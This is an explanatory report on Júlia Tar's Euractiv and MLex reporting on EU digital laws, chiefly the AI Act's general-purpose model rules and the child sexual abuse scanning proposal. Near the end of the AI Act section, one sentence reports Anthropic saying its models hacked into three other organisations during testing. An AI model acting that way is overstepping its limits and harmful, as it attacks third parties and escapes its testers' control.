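# Julia Tar's Euractiv reporting on the EU AI Act and digital policy

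## Julia Tar, Euractiv and how EU laws are reported

Júlia Tar (also spelled Julia Tar) is a Hungarian journalist in Brussels who reports on EU technology laws. She worked for the news site Hungary Today before joining Euractiv, a news outlet on EU affairs, as a technology reporter in March 2023. On 30 September 2024, Roush (2024) reported in *Euractiv tech reporter Tar departs for new opportunity* that she would leave at the end of that week. On 7 October she joined MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, to cover data, privacy and security. In a staff note reprinted in *MLex hires Tar to cover data privacy* (Roush, 2024), MLex's managing editor, Kait Bolongaro, praised her work on "the EU's biggest tech files" but did not name any articles or laws. Tar has a bachelor's degree in English and American studies from Eötvös Loránd University and a master's in journalism from the University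 of Groningen.

Tar's nineteen months at Euractiv included the final negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before she arrived. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the summaries in *Explore every episode of The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a podcast listing for the newsletter.

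### Euractiv and its standards

Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999, and Mediahuis, a publishing group based in Antwerp, owns it. Euractiv divides its policy coverage into eight fields, including technology, and tries to report on laws "upstream of decisions", while officials and politicians are still arguing over them. Its largest readerships are in Belgium, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and the United States, and by its own account its policy articles appeal most to people who work in the field they cover. For the AI Act, those readers would be officials, lobbyists, company lawyers and campaigners, who may well care about a change to a single clause.

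On its standards page, as of July 2024, Euractiv promises "full impartiality" towards governments, institutions, parties and pressure groups, and lists support for European integration among its values. These are largely compatible, since a reporter can be neutral on whether a clause stays in a law while the outlet assumes that an EU law is worth having. A reader who doubts that assumption should allow for it when reading the coverage. *Euractiv Media Network*, a profile by The Trust Project, a consortium of news organisations that sets transparency standards, is little help as an outside check because it repeats Euractiv's impartiality policy almost word for word.

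Euractiv put its funding at 85% private and 15% public. Sponsors and grant-givers can pay for articles by its journalists, and these are labelled "Supported". In 2024 Euractiv listed among its projects AI-CODE and AI4TRUST, which build AI tools against disinformation, so the company had a modest interest of its own in the technology its reporters covered.

At least two editors check every Euractiv article. The editor for the policy field first checks the facts, then a second editor reviews structure and style and verifies the facts again. Eliza Gkritsi, who joined in March 2024, did the first check for technology articles. Editors may therefore have changed some sentences published under Tar's name, and readers cannot tell which.

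### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Cyber Solidarity Act, a smaller, well-documented law from the same period, helps to show the steps. The European Parliament's resolution on that law, *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2024), cites Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the Commission submits a proposal to Parliament.

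The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then each prepare their own version. In Parliament, a committee prepares the text under a lead member called the rapporteur. The committee responsible for the Cyber Solidarity Act adopted its report on 7 December 2023, and the full Parliament decided four days later to open negotiations (Council of the EU, 2024). In the Council, the work is led by the presidency, the member state that chairs it for six months and negotiates for all the governments.

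Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over one common text. Some trilogues are formalities, such as the first one on a child-protection law, which Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material* (2025) describes as brief and essentially a chance for the two sides to present their mandates. Others go on through the night. Newman, MLex's chief correspondent, reported that the AI Act's negotiators talked for 22 hours in December 2023 and stopped without agreement. In spring 2026, a trilogue on amendments to the AI Act collapsed with no deal and no date for another meeting, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

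The presidency has to ask the governments how far it may move in trilogue negotiations, often through Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels. In the paper on the Cyber Solidarity Act, the presidency asked for "an orientation" before the next trilogue and put the budget at the top of the open points. In an April 2026 note on the AI Act amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), it asked governments for flexibility on five topics, including new prohibitions, the deadline for each country to set up a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing AI systems), and the split of powers between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

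When negotiators reach a provisional deal, Coreper and the lead committee in Parliament each vote on it. Both voted on the Cyber Solidarity Act on 20 March 2024, and the committee approved the deal by 39 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council both adopt provisional agreement* (2024). This stage is sometimes more than a formality. Before Coreper voted on the AI Act on 2 February 2024, some feared that Germany, France and Italy would still block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The academic blog expected only editorial changes after that vote.

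The full Parliament and the ministers in the Council vote last. Nover's *How to govern the unknown* reported that Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The Council approved it on 21 May. *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that such a law then appears in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force 20 days later, though most of its duties may apply only after months or years.

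The 2026 amendments went through the same steps. Parliament adopted its position in a vote covered by The EU AI Act Newsletter, and talks with the Council could begin. One trilogue failed, but Coreper then confirmed a compromise text on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

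### Why leaks and unnamed officials matter

Negotiators bargain behind closed doors before the votes that anyone can watch, and by then the wording is almost settled. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists who cover EU decision-making, writes that how Brussels decides "often remains secret". The 22-hour trilogue is an example. The named source in Newman's report was a post on X by Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, who wrote that negotiators had made "lots of progress". Breton had an interest in sounding hopeful, and the phrase doesn't show which articles had changed or who had conceded.

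A reporter who wants more needs a document or a person willing to talk. The Council marked its paper on the Cyber Solidarity Act "LIMITE", its label for documents with restricted circulation. The April 2026 note on the AI Act could be read on the website of the news outlet Table.Media. With such a note, a journalist can report where the presidency hopes to compromise before the other side has heard the offer, so lobbyists and governments follow this kind of reporting closely.

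It is easy to read too much into a leak, though. The April note shows that the presidency asked governments for flexibility on five topics, but not that they granted it, so an article headed "Council to give way on sandboxes" would have gone beyond the note. A leaked draft may also be out of date by the time it is reported. The leaker chooses which draft to pass on and when, perhaps to rally opposition to a clause, and readers seldom learn why.

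An article's wording often shows how much evidence the reporter had. Agence Europe's *CSAM negotiations* cites a presidency note that the agency "was able to consult", so someone there had seen it. Agence Europe's *Polish Presidency of EU Council will leave it to Denmark* (2025) relies on two unnamed sources for its account of a Council working group meeting. Tar (2026), in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, written while she was at MLex, reported the result of a negotiating session with the words "MLex understands". The phrase backs the statement with the outlet's reputation but doesn't show whether it came from a document, one official or several.

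Euractiv's written rules require reporters to name their sources by default. They may withhold a name only if important facts could not otherwise be published and no other source will do, or if naming the person would put them in serious danger. An editor must agree, and the reporter is meant to look for someone who will speak on the record. The article should describe the source as precisely as possible, for instance by ministry. The rules also require Euractiv to clear a leaked document with the source before uploading it, and it may need to remove identifying data from the file.

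The page also calls the use of unnamed sources "rare", which is hard to reconcile with at least some of what Euractiv publishes. A dataset of its articles on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, includes a newsletter of 29 October 2025 in which three unnamed EU diplomats discuss the Commission's budget plans. One political newsletter from a year after Tar left doesn't show how often the technology reporters used unnamed sources, but given how EU laws are made, it would be odd if a Brussels technology desk had not relied on them.

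### Fact, attributed position and analysis

That newsletter, by Eddy Wax, also illustrates three kinds of statement that a news article can contain. The first is a fact taken from a document, such as the parliamentary papers showing that a convicted former member of the European Parliament had gone on receiving at least €30,000 in benefits. The second is a position attributed to someone, such as the three diplomats who had seen no sign that the Commission would amend its budget proposal. The third is the reporter's own analysis, as when Wax called the reluctance to ask taxpayers for more money for Ukraine "a political failure by the EU's elected leadership" without attributing that view to a diplomat or document.

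A fact taken from a document is only as reliable as the document, which may also be out of date. An accurate article can establish that someone took a position, but not that the position is right. Analysis has to be judged as an argument.

In practice, these kinds often appear in the same sentence. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU considering more clarity on tax-related data transfers in digital law reform* that the latest draft of a reform clarified the rules on sending personal data abroad for tax purposes, and that the change followed a request from some member states. Anyone with the draft could confirm the clarification, but readers have to rely on the reporters' account of the request, and the opening summary did not name the countries.

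Journalists can report a view without holding it. On 5 December 2025 MLex published an article by Tar under the headline "EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge". The words "ministers urge" attribute the demand to the ministers, and the headline would be just as accurate if Tar disagreed with them. Without those words, a careless reader could quote the demand as Tar's own. Similarly, an article on AI can quote a company's warning about overregulation or a campaigner's warning about catastrophe without its reporter sharing either view.

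No published opinion of Tar's own on AI risk is known. There is none in the two notices of her career moves or in *Júlia Tar*, her event moderator entry in The Parliament Magazine. The three MLex articles mentioned above, two by her alone and one with Newman, were published after she left Euractiv and deal with other digital rules. She may well have a view, but it would be a guess to call her worried or relaxed about AI based on her news reporting.

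### Tar's work and that of her colleagues

Several people covered technology at Euractiv in these years, and the best-known scoop on the AI Act came from Luca Bertuzzi, another of its journalists at the time. Scientific American's *Europe’s New AI Rules Could Go Global* credits him with leaking a draft of the Act on 22 January 2024. That was eleven days before Coreper voted and more than seven weeks before Parliament did, so outsiders could read the compromise while governments could still, in principle, reject it. The article wrongly says that Parliament agreed the Act with the European Council, the summit of national leaders. Many readers confuse that body with the Council of the EU, where ministers sit, which is the one that makes law with Parliament.

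Bertuzzi and Tar are easier to confuse because both later wrote for MLex. Bertuzzi was writing there by 28 October 2024 (*Progress of EU's AI Act implementation recounted in presentation to lawmakers*, Bertuzzi, 2024), three weeks after Tar started. Bertuzzi was the service's senior AI correspondent, while Tar covered data, privacy and security.

Others at Euractiv wrote about the AI Act once it was law. The podcast listing summarises eleven issues of *The EU AI Act Newsletter* from mid-May to the end of September 2024, when Tar was still on the staff. The summaries credit Euractiv articles to Gkritsi, to Gkritsi and Théophane Hartmann together, and to Jacob Wulff Wold, and do not mention Tar. They cover only the first items of each issue, so they are weak evidence of how much she wrote on AI that summer, but her absence is a good reason not to credit her with a Euractiv article merely because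 it was on her beat.

The byline, which names an article's author or authors, is the safest guide to who wrote it. Euractiv prints it between the headline and the text, and marks articles that draw on a news agency with the agency's name. Two names mean the article was joint work, but the byline doesn't show who did which part of the reporting, such as finding the document or calling diplomats. Copies in databases can omit some of the names. The Hugging Face dataset lists Wax as the sole author of the October 2025 newsletter, but the text also names a co-writer, Nicoletta Ionta, as well as ten contributors and two editors.

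## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and Tar's coverage of them

No Euractiv article about the AI Act has a confirmed Tar byline. She may well have written some, since she was on the staff during the final negotiations, but without a confirmed article nobody can say which provisions she covered or how accurately.

### Five articles from 2024

Five articles that Euractiv published during Tar's last seven months there are on subjects a technology reporter would cover. Euractiv's *Artificial Intelligence*, a listing of the site's AI section as of July 2024, gives a headline and short summary for each but does not name the reporters.

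Only one of the five has known authors, and they are Gkritsi and Hartmann, not Tar. According to *Explore every episode of The EU AI Act Newsletter*, they reported in July that Parliament was considering a group to monitor how the Commission applied the Act. By late October, two members of Parliament, McNamara and Benifei, were to lead the monitoring.

An article from spring 2024 quoted experts who thought that the Act's global effects "might be overstated". The Act binds companies outside the EU if they offer their AI in the EU, but early evidence that other countries would copy it was mixed at best. By January 2025, South Korea was the only other jurisdiction to have passed a comprehensive AI law.

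Two more articles, from around May, covered the AI Office. The first reported that the Commission thought the office was progressing rapidly, while outsiders worried about its timetable and lack of a leader. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* describes the same worries in more detail. The Commission had listed 64 things for the office to deliver, hiring was slow, and three members of Parliament thought the Commission wasn't recruiting openly enough.

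The second article reported that the Commission's technology department was reorganising "one if its units" (sic) to handle the Act, with Lucilla Sioli in charge. This understated the change. The Commission turned a whole directorate into the AI Office, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). The new body had five units, covering regulation, safety, research, AI for social benefit and innovation policy, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*.

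The worry about leadership passed within weeks. By 17 June the office had filled all but two of its senior posts, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The worry about staffing was better founded. The office was supposed to have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In 2024 it had about 60.

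The last of the five, from June or July, drew on a Commission document "seen by Euractiv" and reported that the Commission expected to class AI components for cybersecurity and emergency services in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category covers the safety components of certain regulated products and uses such as screening job applicants, and it carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. Two years later the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

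The podcast listing doesn't show who wrote the other four. It starts in May 2024, so it leaves out Tar's first fourteen months, including all the trilogues. One summary, from 16 September 2024, concerns a controversy over the hiring of the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, but it breaks off after the words "Euractiv's Tech", just before the reporter's name, which could be Tar's or a colleague's.

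### Models, systems and their duties

The Act distinguishes models from systems. GPT-4 is a model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. ChatGPT is a system because OpenAI has added an interface and other components through which people use the model. The European Commission applies the same test to AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

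In 2023, Parliament used the term "foundation model" for a model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final Act instead uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The terms cover much the same models, but only the second has legal force. Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk, meaning their capabilities are so advanced that harm could spread widely through the many products built on them.

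| What a company provides | Its main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| A free and open-source general-purpose model without systemic risk | Adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
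| A general-purpose model with systemic risk, open-source or not | All the duties in the first row; also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion |
| A system built on a model | Duties that depend on the use, from none for a spam filter to strict ones for a high-risk system |

A company can appear in more than one row. OpenAI provides both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, while a recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on GPT-4 provides only a system. The firm must meet the high-risk duties for its tool, and it needs OpenAI's documentation to do so. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide the model from those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product and those that use the product.

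Fine-tuners are harder to classify because they change a model that somebody else built. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Few companies that adapt a leading model will come close to that threshold.

### The compute threshold

Nobody has a reliable direct measure of systemic risk, so the Act uses computation as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common estimate of that number is

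training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, so the Act would presume systemic risk. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24 and fall just under the threshold, though users would probably struggle to tell the two versions apart. Both totals are far above the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses, together with the ability to generate language, to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models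 start to apply tomorrow* gives that figure.

Under the Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because a large number of businesses use it.

Training computation may also be becoming a worse guide to capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get some of their ability from computation that happens after the initial training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold may miss this computation unless regulators interpret the phrase "cumulative compute used for [models'] training" very broadly. It also suggests that the Act works in practice because the authorities already know the few companies with leading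 models. If many more companies could build such models, that informal knowledge would no longer be enough. The Commission's power to designate models helps only with models that somebody has noticed.

### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

None of these rules were in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated AI according to its use. In the first half of 2022, when France chaired the Council, governments added duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency, which followed, proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk duties, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. These dates support Uuk (2026), who argues in *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that critics tell an incomplete story when they conclude, as they often do, that ChatGPT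 caught the lawmakers unprepared.

In May 2023, Parliament's two lead committees instead agreed on a text with separate duties for providers of foundation models. The duties, in a new Article 28b, applied to every foundation model, whatever its risk category. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called them perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position in June.

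Spain chaired the Council that autumn and sought a compromise. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), the Spanish presidency proposed tiers, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, and the talks at first made progress. In early November, Euractiv reported that Parliament's lead negotiators had suggested a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models. A copy of that article on an Italian discussion forum shows no author.

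That November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the risk lies in how people use AI and not in the model itself, so the law should regulate uses. They feared that untested rules would hold back European developers. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to compete with much larger American ones. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead of legal duties. Developers would publish a standard description of each model, and there would be no penalties at first.

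The argument had some merit in 2023. Methods for testing large models were immature, and a law that prescribed them in detail might have required the wrong ones for years. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than start-ups.

Supporters of binding rules replied that a business that builds on a model usually can't inspect the training data or fix the model's faults. If the law covered only uses, that business would carry the legal risk for defects that only the model's developer could fix. They said this would hurt many more European companies than it helped, because far more of them build on models than train them. They also argued that a code without penalties would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was supposed to restrain. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, wrote in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Big Tech had lobbied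 against such rules during the trilogues. The largest American developers also stood to gain from a proposal meant to protect small European ones, though their lobbying doesn't make the argument for it wrong.

The argument about who can fix a fault seems stronger, at least for the most capable models. The tiers also addressed part of the three governments' concern, since a start-up with a less capable model would face only the lighter duties.

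Euractiv reported that the talks had "hit the brakes" over foundation models, but no confirmed byline links the article to Tar. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress, nine days before the trilogue that was supposed to settle the law.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It put duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those with systemic risk, a category absent from the earlier drafts. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes much of the substance to Parliament, the structure to the Council, and guidance to the Commission. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but the deal kept their idea of a code as a way for providers to show that they meet the law. The legal duties apply whether or not a provider signs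 the code.

### Writing the code of practice

The Act left most of the detail to that code. For example, the Act requires a provider to assess systemic risks but doesn't set out which tests to run or how often. Whoever wrote the code would therefore decide much of what the law meant in practice, and the argument of 2023 resumed over its drafting.

In July 2024 seven members of Parliament complained to the AI Office that the Commission planned to involve only the model providers at first, and that providers might end up defining their own obligations. The Commission then opened the process to many more participants. Eleven technology industry associations asked for more time to respond to its consultation and got it, according to the podcast listing. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first online meeting on 30 September. The consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions, and providers disagreed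 with other groups over how much data to disclose and how to assess risk. Wulff Wold wrote Euractiv's report on the meeting, which took place during Tar's last week at Euractiv.

Independent experts chaired the working groups and produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face objected that the first draft's list of systemic risks focused too much on remote hazards and overlooked more immediate ones. Academics at the Leverhulme Centre for Future Intelligence saw significant improvements in the second draft but wanted stronger outside assessment of models and more attention to the computation a model uses while answering. In March 2025, several politicians who had shaped the Act warned against a "dangerous" weakening of the rules that would spare companies such as OpenAI and Google.

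The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. On 18 July the Commission adopted its guidelines on which companies and models the duties cover, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers had about two weeks with both documents before the duties began.

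### The rules as they stand

The Act applies in stages. The bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, started on 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, the subject of the Euractiv article on connected devices.

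The Commission could not fine model providers during the first year of these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and evaluate models itself through the AI Office.

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) saw the rules for these models as a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but doubted whether the EU could enforce them. In 2026 a Polish member of Parliament, Piotr Müller, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to do so, after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The Commission answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140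 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had therefore reached the size announced in May 2024, though not by the date the Law Society of Ireland had given.

The Commission was still expanding the office when its new powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported the expansion on 31 July, the same day Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

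## Cybersecurity, child protection and online platforms in Tar's coverage

Tar has a confirmed byline on only one Euractiv article on these subjects, "EU Commission's microtargeting to promote law on child abuse under scrutiny", published on 16 October 2023. The Commission had bought adverts on X to promote a proposed law against child sexual abuse online while Parliament and EU governments were still debating it. No confirmed Tar article from her Euractiv years covers the Cyber Solidarity Act, the Cyber Resilience Act or cloud security certification.

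She may have written two more articles about the same proposal. In April and May 2023, soon after she joined, Euractiv reported that a study for Parliament and an opinion by the Council's lawyers had both criticised it, but neither article has a confirmed author. A short report of 14 June 2024 about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has no confirmed author either. Euractiv reported, based on Meta's blog post, that the company was pausing the launch of its AI tools in Europe after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The headline put "request" in quotation marks, perhaps because companies can find it hard to refuse a regulator.

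### The adverts on X

The Commission proposed the law in May 2022. It would allow authorities to order messaging, email and hosting companies to search their users' content for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Opponents call it "chat control". By September 2023, several of the governments whose approval it needed had doubts.

The Commission's home affairs department launched its advertising campaign on 15 September, according to Alexandra Geese (2023), a German Green MEP. In *The Commission’s microtargeting campaign on X about its controversial chat control proposal*, the Dutch liberal MEP in 't Veld (2023) said the campaign covered at least seven countries and objected to the adverts' "emotional techniques".

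Microtargeting means showing an advert only to people with particular traits or interests. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to publish information about its adverts. According to ARTICLE 19's open letter *Concerns that Commission is giving privileged access to AI industry* (2023), these records showed that the campaign had selected people by their religious and political views. Article 26(3) of the Act bans platforms from using such sensitive data to target adverts. The letter added that the campaign ran in countries whose governments had opposed or questioned the proposal, and accused the department of trying to pressure them.

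Ylva Johansson, then the home affairs commissioner, called it "standard normal practice" to target messages at voters and policymakers before a Council vote, according to Geese. That doesn't address the use of religious and political data, though it may be a fair answer to people who dislike government advertising. On the day Tar's article appeared, Geese asked the Commission whether the department knew about the ban.

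Tar's headline presented the microtargeting as a fact, which X's records supported, but described it as "under scrutiny" rather than illegal. No authority had yet ruled on whether it was legal.

A month later noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint against the department for breaking EU data protection law. It was also considering one against X, according to Euronews (2023). In June 2024 the Commission answered questions from members of Parliament, saying it had wanted to reach "users most likely interested in that information" and had not used the personal data of specific X users, according to MLex's *Campaign to promote law to combat CSAM* (2024). This is a weak defence, because an advertiser can choose an audience by its political interests without seeing anybody's data if the platform uses the data on its behalf. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which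 oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the campaign had broken the rules and reprimanded the Commission.

Critics also accused the Commission of using misleading statistics in the campaign. Euronews cited a post aimed at adults in the Netherlands, which claimed that 95% of Dutch people supported detection. Opponents cite a public consultation by the Commission, in which over 80% of respondents opposed scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Chat Control*, the website of Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of Parliament who helped negotiate Parliament's position. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so this figure doesn't measure public opinion.

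### Detection orders and encryption

A detection order requires a company to search its service for signs of child sexual abuse. Under the Commission's proposal, an order could cover known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust for sexual purposes. To find known images, software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a list of fingerprints. No such list exists for new images or grooming, so a machine-learning system has to flag suspicious pictures and conversations, and it will make more mistakes. A new EU centre would filter the resulting reports and forward them to national authorities and Europol, according to the European Parliament's *How the EU is fighting child sexual abuse online*.

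The proposal covered services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp. The sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company cannot search its contents. To obey an order, the company would have to give itself a way to decrypt messages or make the phone search them before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning.

People use encrypted services so that only the recipient learns what they send. Client-side scanning removes that guarantee, even though it leaves the encryption itself intact, because the phone reports some messages to others. In 2024 more than 270 scientists argued in an open letter that scanning at the point of upload defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption. The Brussels Times' *Belgian EU Presidency widely criticised over 'chat control' vote* quotes their warning that third parties could exploit the new weaknesses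 and that the scanning would be easy to evade. For example, Breyer writes that abusers typically upload their images as encrypted archives and share only the links and passwords, which the software wouldn't recognise.

### Arguments over scanning

Johansson defended the law in a post on the European Commission's website the day before Tar's article appeared. She was responding to an investigation into lobbying over the proposal, and insisted that the law would benefit children and no individual company. Under the proposal, providers would first have to prevent abuse on their services, and could face an order only if prevention failed. Companies had been detecting abuse material for more than ten years, and Johansson wrote that this rescued children, some very young, from ongoing rapes.

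This detection is voluntary, so companies can stop at any time, and some do much less than others. For private messages, it also depends on a temporary exemption from the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of communications. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, wants a permanent law. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* argues that protection from sexual abuse is a human right and doesn't conflict with privacy.

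The Commission has also cited a Europol-backed investigation that began with a report from an online company and led to the rescue of 146 children worldwide. Breyer replies that the company provided cloud storage, so the case doesn't show a need to search private messages. He is right about messages, but the proposal also covered cloud storage, and the case supports that part of it.

Privacy advocates object most to searching the messages of people who aren't suspected of a crime. The Council's lawyers warned that screening everyone's communications would affect the rights to privacy and data protection. In a separate case in February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that a requirement to weaken end-to-end encryption "cannot be regarded as necessary in a democratic society". The court is not an EU body, but all EU countries accept its jurisdiction.

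Opponents also expect a huge number of false alarms. If people send N innocent messages a day and the software wrongly flags a share f of them, then

false alarms per day = f × N

Breyer estimates that software with a 99% hit rate would produce a billion false alarms a day on WhatsApp, which carries about 100 billion messages a day. This assumes the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, but a hit rate normally measures how much of the illegal material the software finds. Fingerprint matching should also have a much lower false-alarm rate than a system that has to judge new images. Still, if the software wrongly flagged only one message in a million, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

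Police records are better evidence, though they are easy to misread. Irish police found actual abuse material in 852 of 4,192 reports, or about 20%. They marked another 471, or 11%, as false positives, and the rest fell into neither group. In Germany, according to Breyer, the federal police consider around half of the reports they receive criminally irrelevant. Even a correctly identified nude picture may be one that teenagers willingly sent to each other.

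The critics seem to be right about encrypted messages, since scanning them would weaken everyone's security and careful offenders could avoid the scans. Their case against fingerprint matching on unencrypted services is weaker, because this method leaves encryption intact and produces fewer errors than the others.

### The proposal after Tar's article

Parliament adopted much of the critics' position in November 2023. It wanted to allow searches of private messages only with a judge's warrant, and only for people or groups reasonably suspected of links to abuse material. It also excluded end-to-end encrypted services.

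The governments took two more years to agree on a position. In spring 2024, when Tar was still at Euractiv, the Belgian presidency proposed "upload moderation", under which users would have to consent to scanning or lose the ability to send photos and links. The presidency withdrew the proposal before a planned vote in June. Another attempt failed that December because it lacked a qualified majority, the weighted majority the Council needs to pass most laws.

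Denmark tried again in 2025. Its early October text limited detection to visual content and web addresses and kept the consent rule for encrypted services (Council of the EU, 2025). Authorities could order a search for new images only if they had already ordered one for known images, and software would have to hide users' identities before a person checked the results. Germany said it would vote against the text. On 30 October Denmark announced that it would drop mandatory orders and seek a permanent basis for voluntary scanning (IWF, 2025). The IWF welcomed the effort to avoid a legal gap but wanted a more ambitious law. *CSAM Regulation*, in the EU criminal law journal eucrim, calls the change a "softer approach". The governments' ambassadors endorsed the change in November, and trilogues began on 9 December.

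By then both sides had moved away from the Commission's original plan. Parliament wanted mandatory searches of suspects only, while the governments wanted to let companies decide whether to scan, without requiring any suspicion. Breyer considers the governments' version mass surveillance too, and objects to its age checks, which he says would end anonymous messaging and email accounts.

Tar was covering the proposal again by this time, now for MLex. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Mix of orders, checks proposed for EU child sexual abuse material detection*, reported on a plan put forward on 8 April by Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency. The plan, which the reporters had seen, combined mandatory orders with voluntary checks and gave an EU-level body a limited role.

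The negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law, according to a May 2026 Council of the EU paper. Neither detection orders nor companies' own searches under the law would cover such content. The negotiators remained deadlocked over detection orders for other services. Javier Zarzalejos, Parliament's lead negotiator, told its civil liberties committee on 6 May that he was determined to finish the talks, according to Agence Europe's *‘CSAM’ Regulation*. Breyer's timeline listed a fifth and final round for 29 June, with adoption expected in July. In another MLex article that year, Tar reported that negotiators had failed to reach a final deal.

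The EU extended the temporary exemption in 2024, but Parliament rejected another extension on 26 March 2026, and it expired in early April. Johansson had warned in 2023 that without a new law there would be "a complete ban" on detection once the exemption ended. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue to scan messages, according to Breyer, who considers this illegal. The EU restored the exemption in July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028.
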